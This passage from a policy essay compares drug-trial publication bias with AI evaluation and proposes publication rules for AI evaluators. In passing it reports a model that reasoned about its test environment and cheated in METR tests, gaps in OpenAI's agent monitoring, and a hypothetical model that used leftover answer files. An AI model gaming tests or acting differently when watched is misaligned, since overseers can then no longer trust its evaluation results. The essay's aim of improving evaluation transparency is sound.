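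Some unfavorable findings have been published even where developers had approval rights. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating research and development didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an explanation of the differences. In October it reported that testers had found new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. These cases show that developers sometimes accept public criticism, but we can't tell from them how many other findings developers kept private.

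A developer may also release a model without disclosing any outside assessment of a particular risk. *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks for Claude Mythos 5.1, although the company's own conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence. An outsider can't tell from this whether no such assessment existed or one was kept private.

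These arrangements could allow something like journal shopping. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so a company that disliked one evaluator's methods could hire another next time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn about companies "shopping for favorable auditors". They also note that the contracts are rarely public and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. As in medicine, outsiders would need to know why a company changed evaluators before calling it shopping.

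### Government tests

Government testing bodies could provide a more independent record, but in June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI, a US government testing body, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was to last while officials carried out a new executive order on AI and security. CAISI continued to test models internally.

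The order asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August but told a few technology companies that they would not publish it (Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say which companies took part.

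Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal agencies for the framework and related records. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argued that some national security tests could involve classified information and that it had no obligation to broadcast everything else. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

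The refusal is evidence of secrecy about how the government tests models, but it doesn't suggest that officials are hiding a particular bad result, and the classified parts may need protection. Unless the government changes its policy, though, researchers won't be able to use its tests the way Turner's team used the FDA's reviews of antidepressants.

International testing is more open, but a few countries do most of it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three published exercises by a network of ten government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated material into Kiswahili for a 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute in that position can help design a test without being able to check or repeat the result by itself.

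### Where the comparison with medicine fails

AI developers don't need journals to reach customers, reporters and officials, who will read a system card published on the developer's own website the day a model is released. Location bias therefore matters much less, and usually no editor can reject a weak report. AI developers may still get some of the trust that a journal's name earns a drug company among doctors by using a well-known evaluator or placing high on a leaderboard.

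Favourable results are also harder to identify in AI evaluation than in drug trials. A drug company wants its drug to look effective and safe. An AI developer wants high scores for coding, but a high score on a biological weapons test may delay a release or require expensive safeguards. For such tests, a developer can get a reassuring result by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability. This is why the missing descriptions of testing methods in the three 2025 reports matter.

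Models also change much faster than drugs. Brundage's team warn that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust a model or the software around it. A delay of two years or more, which is common for drug trials, would make most AI evaluations useless. Even a few weeks' delay could matter if customers start using a model before an unfavourable report appears.

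Fast testing also makes results easier to check. Once a model is public, outsiders can often repeat a benchmark cheaply, as SecureBio did with o3 and o1, whereas a doctor who doubts a drug trial can't repeat it with 400 new patients. But outsiders can't easily check tests on internal models or on versions the developer never releases. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect a test and behave differently. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, so even a fully published result may be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

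Some AI results are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could help another attacker, and a description of a security weakness could help a hacker before the developer fixes it. The nearest equivalent in medicine is patients' privacy, but sponsors can usually remove personal details and still report the main result, whereas in AI the result itself may be sensitive. The checklist that Reed's team used accepts an outside party's confirmation in place of details that a developer withholds for security.

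The biggest difference for researchers is that AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files. Turner's team could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA knew about all of them. Nobody has a list of every test that AI developers and evaluators have started, so there is no total to compare with the published results. METR's pilot had the same problem on a small scale. Its report covers four companies, but any participant could leave silently, so readers can't tell whether other companies joined and then withdrew.

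## Which publication rules should AI evaluation organisations adopt?

AI evaluation organisations should register each evaluation before testing, publicly list every evaluation they begin, and refuse contracts that let a developer suppress unfavourable findings. Five further rules would address smaller problems. Evaluators can follow most of these rules without the developer's agreement when they test a model that anyone can use, but they need that agreement for unreleased models.

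Developers now have some reason to agree to publication rules. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and evaluators still have no uniform rules.

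### Registering an evaluation before testing

The article on Study 329 could present eight main outcomes instead of two because few readers could see the protocol. AI evaluators have similar freedom if they choose the tasks, the scoring or the pass mark after seeing what a model can do. They can prevent this by posting a dated plan in a public repository before testing. The plan should name the model, the tasks, the main measure and the result that would count as a warning.

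*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives a detailed protocol for preregistering AI evaluations and compares AI developers' incentives with those of drug companies. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan before they collect data. At the end of the last phase, they add the final report and explain every departure from the plan.

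The usual objections to registration are that it takes too much work and discourages exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that it mostly shifts work earlier, when mistakes are easier to fix, and that evaluators may depart from the plan if they explain why. They accept that the protocol doesn't suit very short evaluations, which is a serious limit because developers often give outside testers little time. A one-page plan would still fit into a few days, and an evaluator that runs the same benchmark on every new model could register the method once.

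It is harder for an AI evaluator than for a drug company to prove that its plan came before the test. A company can't easily treat 400 patients in secret, but an evaluator may be able to run a benchmark in an afternoon and register it the next day. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering tests of models that don't exist yet. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their full method on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released after that date. An evaluator of an unreleased model could register its plan before the developer grants access and ask the developer to confirm the date of access.

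A public plan might also help a developer train its model for the test. To avoid this, the evaluator can keep the plan private and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. If the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the text has changed. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding page for a small project, describes work on advance commitments that outsiders can verify. By late August 2026, the project had progressed only to a first conversation about a pilot.

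According to the same page, a US government draft, NIST AI 800-2, also compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The draft comes from CAISI, the government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) explains that the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary and applies only to automated benchmarks. CAISI took comments on it until 31 March 2026.

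Few evaluators are known to register their plans. Carro's team cite a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute that registration speeds up its work. Their six examples cover five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so they don't show how well the protocol works in a live evaluation. Someone also has to compare each plan with the report, though language models could do much of that work.

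### Listing every evaluation begun

Evaluators could keep a shared public list of the evaluations they start. This would be a partial substitute for the FDA's files, which exposed the unpublished antidepressant trials. Each entry would need only the evaluator, developer, subject, start date and current status, such as "testing", "published", "abandoned" or "blocked by the developer".

Keeping such a list would take a few minutes per evaluation, and it may be the most valuable of these rules because it makes breaches of the others visible. If an evaluator begins 20 evaluations and publishes 12, readers can ask about the other eight. If a developer drops one evaluator and hires another to test the same model, the list shows both evaluations, and outsiders can ask why the developer switched.

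Developers will object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The evaluator can leave out the model's name until the developer releases the model, or until a fixed date if that never happens. Until then, the entry would show only that an evaluation of an unnamed model began in March.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider a similar minimum for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The public would learn which developer hosted the assessment, what it was for and when it took place, even if the findings were never published. They warn that such a statement may create false confidence, because readers can assume that a developer passed when it only took part. The "blocked" label would reduce that risk, though some readers would then assume the results were bad even when the developer had an innocent reason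 for blocking them.

A list kept by evaluators would still omit the tests that developers run themselves, including tests of private model versions on leaderboards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from papers, leaderboards and developers' reports. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. The site shows undisclosed details as gaps, but it can't show a test that nobody has mentioned. The paper leaves commitments made before testing to separate registration systems.

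### A right to publish

Marketing staff wanted to hold back a failed gabapentin trial, and they could because the company controlled the paper. To prevent this in AI evaluation, contracts should give the evaluator the right to publish and limit the changes the developer can request. The developer might have 14 days to point out factual errors and ask for confidential or dangerous details to be removed. If it doesn't reply in time, the evaluator publishes.

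Evaluation organisations should let developers remove text only for narrow reasons. Amodei has proposed allowing developers to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not merely unfavourable findings. Charnock and colleagues describe similar limits, and add that the evaluator should keep control of the text and state whether any removal affects its conclusions. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months.

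Contracts have often been looser than this. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Reuters saw another contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

"Commercially sensitive" is the weakest of Amodei's categories. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a developer treats as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how a developer monitors its AI agents could interest both a rival and a regulator. Someone other than the developer should settle such disputes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues,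 2026) proposes a neutral arbitration authority that would make binding decisions when a developer refuses an evaluator's request for information. This authority could also rule on removals, but it doesn't exist yet.

Evaluators who insist on these terms may lose access, and even a restricted evaluation can find problems that the developer then fixes. METR's pilot at Anthropic found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Charnock's team therefore discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but not the announcement that the assessment took place. The clause is a reasonable compromise for a first engagement if the public list records each use of it. An evaluator should not accept it indefinitely, because a developer could then publish good results and block bad ones.

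### Reporting every version and run

Journal readers could find two successful trials of vilazodone but not the five failed ones. An evaluator can mislead readers in the same way by testing several versions of a model, or testing one version several times, and reporting only the result it prefers.

Suppose a model solves 52% of a set of hacking tasks on average, and its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, each run has about a 25% chance of falling below 50%. With five runs, the chance that at least one falls below 50% is 77% (1 − 0.748⁵). The developer could then avoid the safeguards by reporting only that run, even though the score is genuine.

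Evaluators should therefore report how many versions and runs there were, and give the average and the range. STREAM, the checklist that Reed's team used to grade three developers' reports, already covers part of this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts and provide a three-page template (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Its criteria include reporting the exact version tested, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and whether the developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong. But they apply to the tests that a report describes, and none requires the developer to say whether it ran others and left them out.

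Keeping this record takes little effort, since testing software can log each run automatically. Yet Reuel's team found that 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether such a gap comes from chance, a different method or reporting only the best run.

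An outside evaluator needs to list only the model versions it received, and can call them A, B and C. It should also say whether the public got one of them or a newer version. Developers may object to a fuller list on the grounds that they produce hundreds of intermediate versions, and that listing them all would be useless to readers and valuable to rivals.

Model versions matter even more in studies that resemble drug trials, in which researchers give an AI model to some participants, chosen at random, and compare their performance on a task with that of the others. If the developer updates the model during the study, the participants haven't all received the same treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends using the same version throughout. It sets out 33 guidelines and draws on medicine's reporting standards, including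 CONSORT.

One of its recommendations, lowering the significance threshold for new claims about cause and effect from the usual P value of 0.05 to 0.005, would be expensive. A study would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. The expense may be justified before a major decision, but it could put such trials beyond a small evaluator's budget.

### Naming the place and date in advance

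Pfizer could delay publishing the results of its unfavourable gabapentin trials because it had not publicly committed to a date. Evaluators should state in the registration where they will publish and by when. Drug sponsors get a year to report results, which would be too long for AI models. A sensible deadline might be the day of the model's release, or 30 days after testing ends if the model is already public.

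Where results are published matters less in AI evaluation than in medicine, but an evaluator could still announce reassuring results on its home page and put worrying ones in an appendix to another organisation's system card. PREP-Eval doesn't fully prevent this, because evaluators don't decide how and where to communicate the results until its last phase, when they already know what they found.

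A fixed publication date may force an evaluator to publish before it understands a surprising result. In that case, it could publish what it has, label it preliminary, and set a new date for the final report, explaining the delay. Readers would see any repeated extensions or missed dates.

### Disclosing money and access

Readers of drug trial papers often couldn't tell that a company had hired the writer or analysed the data. AI evaluation organisations should state who paid for each evaluation, what free computing they received, and what other business they do with the developer.

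Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, shows why the last item matters. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has disclosed the relationship, so readers can take it into account, but Accenture may still have reason to keep a large business partner happy.

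Disclosure does not necessarily prevent bias. Medical journals have long published authors' financial interests, yet company trials still favour the sponsor's drug more often than other trials do. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure, waiting periods before people move between evaluators and developers, and standard contract terms so that a developer gains less by switching evaluators. Kalkar's team would use a central fund to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. Disclosure is worth having in the meantime because an evaluator can start immediately and it costs almost nothing.

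The report should also describe the evaluator's access, including how long the evaluator had, which safeguards were switched on, and which requests the developer refused. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, says that evaluators must describe the context well enough for readers to judge how far the results apply elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues go further and would let an evaluator formally conclude that it had too little evidence. A developer could then no longer get a favourable report by withholding information or access that might have revealed problems.

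### Marking later changes

Most of the trials COMPare checked contained undeclared changes to their outcomes. Evaluators will need to change their plans at least as often, because AI agents do things nobody expected. For example, METR could hardly have planned for all the ways GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

Evaluation organisations should declare each change to their plans, with its date and reason, and give the result they had planned to report as well as the new one. Kalkar's team similarly want reports to separate planned tests from later exploration. The main drawback is a longer and less tidy report. Some readers will also treat every change as suspicious, but a short explanation should satisfy most of them, and hiding the change would look worse if readers found out.

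The same record should cover edits that a developer requests. If METR and Redwood Research had published the main conclusions of their draft OpenAI report beside the final ones, readers could have judged how much the company's comments mattered. Developers might comment less frankly if their remarks could become public, so the evaluator could list the resulting changes without quoting the comments.

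An old report can also mislead if nobody marks it as out of date. Brundage's team propose that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. Kalkar's team would tie every finding to a particular version and use, so that a new version needs a new review.

### Publishing null and unfavourable results

Like the Rennes investigators, small AI evaluators may lack the time to write up their results. An evaluator that raises money by warning about dangerous models also has little reason to write up a test in which the model did nothing alarming. If evaluators publish only the alarming tests, AI will look more dangerous than it is, just as selective publication made antidepressants look more effective than they were.

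Evaluators should commit to publishing some result from every evaluation they finish. A null result needs only a page or two covering the registered plan, the scores and the main limitations, which is far less work than a journal article.

The best argument against requiring evaluators to publish null results is that a null result can come from a bad test. A model may fail at a dangerous task because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too little time, and a developer could quote the failure as proof of safety. But if the evaluator keeps the result to itself, nobody else can notice that the test was weak. The evaluator should publish the result, describe how hard it tried to bring out the model's full ability, and call the result inconclusive if the effort was small.

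### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some results would help an attacker, so an evaluator can't always publish everything. It can still tell the public that the evaluation took place and who has seen the full report.

For a security weakness, delaying publication is usually enough. The evaluator tells the developer at once and publishes after the repair, or on a fixed date if the developer has not repaired it by then. If only some details are dangerous, the evaluator can remove them and publish the conclusion. STREAM recommends giving the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then states publicly that it has seen them.

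In rare cases, a result may be too dangerous to publish, for instance if it shows that a particular method reliably gets a model to help with a biological weapon. The evaluator can then seal the report. Under the system proposed by Kalkar's team, the developer and an oversight body would receive the full findings, regulators and courts would get them when the developer had to take corrective action, and the public would get a structured statement of the test's scope, overall result and limits. For the most dangerous findings, the evaluator might have to delay publishing even the overall result.

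If evaluators seal only alarming reports, however, everyone will infer from a seal that the model is dangerous. To avoid this, an evaluator should decide in advance which subjects to seal. For example, it might seal the detailed results of every biological weapons test for six months, whether the model did well or badly.

Developers could also use danger as an excuse to remove too much, as drug companies did when they cited privacy to black out whole patient narratives. The evaluator or an outside body should therefore decide what to seal, and each decision should have a review date. The outside body must also be free to publish, which rules out CAISI for as long as the government keeps it from doing so.

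### An evaluation from contract to report

Suppose a nonprofit tests whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks without human help. The developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards if the model solves at least half of 200 tasks. The developer supplies version A, which solves 56% of the tasks on average, then retrains it and supplies version B.

Version B solves an average of 104 out of 200 tasks, or 52%, over five runs (49%, 50%, 52%, 53% and 56%). The evaluators then discover that 20 of the tasks contained a leftover file with the answer, and that the model used the file every time. Without those tasks, it solves an average of 84 out of 180, or 47%.

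The published report could be accurate even if it said only that the model solved 47% of the tasks, below the level that requires extra safeguards.

| What happened | What a reader could check without the rules | What a reader could check with them |
|---|---|---|
| The contract gave the developer 14 days to review the draft | Nothing | The review terms, and whether the developer missed the deadline |
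| The plan named the average over all 200 tasks as the main measure | Nothing | That the planned result was 52%, above the limit |
| The evaluators tested two versions | Only the final score of the version reported | Both versions' scores, and which version the developer released |
| They ran version B five times | Nothing | All five scores |
| They dropped 20 faulty tasks after seeing the results | Nothing | The date, the reason, and the result with and without those tasks |
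| The developer asked them to remove a method of attack and a comparison with the 50% limit | Nothing | That they removed the method, kept the comparison, and stand by the conclusion |
| The developer paid for $50,000 of computing | Nothing, unless someone chose to mention it | The amount and the source |

The evaluators were probably right to drop the faulty tasks, even though this favoured the developer. But with 180 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the test can't show whether the model's true ability is above 50%. A reader with the full record could see this and might ask the developer to add the safeguards anyway.

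The reader still couldn't tell whether the developer had privately run the same tasks on ten other versions of the model, or whether a more skilled team could have got the model to solve more tasks.

### Acting alone, by contract or through law

| Rule | What an evaluator can do alone | What needs a developer's consent | What probably needs law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register first | Publish or seal a dated plan | Confirm when access began | – |
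| List all evaluations | List tests of public models | List tests of unreleased models | List developers' own tests |
| Right to publish | Refuse bad contracts | Sign good ones | Give an arbitrator binding powers |
| Report versions and runs | Report all its own runs | Identify unreleased versions | Cover versions that no outsider sees |
| Name place and date | Set and keep a date | Accept a deadline for reviewing drafts | – |
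| Disclose money and access | Disclose its income | Allow disclosure of access terms | Change who pays |
| Mark changes | Keep a public record | Allow a record of requested edits | – |
| Publish null and unfavourable results | Publish tests of public models | Allow publication for unreleased ones | Penalise suppression |

An evaluator that demands strict terms by itself may lose the work to a more flexible competitor. Medical editors avoided a similar problem by having many leading journals require trial registration at the same time. Evaluators could jointly refuse to let a developer cite their work in a system card unless the evaluators can publish the full report, apart from dangerous details. The developer would then have to accept the terms or leave the evaluation out of its system card. According to Charnock's team, a group called the AI Evaluator Forum has already set out minimum conditions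 for embedded assessments, which evaluators could use as a starting point.

A joint refusal won't help with tests that developers run and never mention, and it won't protect a developer's staff who talk to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Charnock's team want assessment contracts to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, but an evaluator's contract can't easily protect the developer's employees.

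Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California has created an official status for verification organisations, but doesn't require developers to use one. As Kalkar's team summarise them, these laws mostly settle who may audit, how often and for which risks. Legislators could add a duty to register audits and publish at least a summary of each one. They should also decide who will check compliance and impose penalties, given how weakly the FDA has enforced the law on posting trial results.
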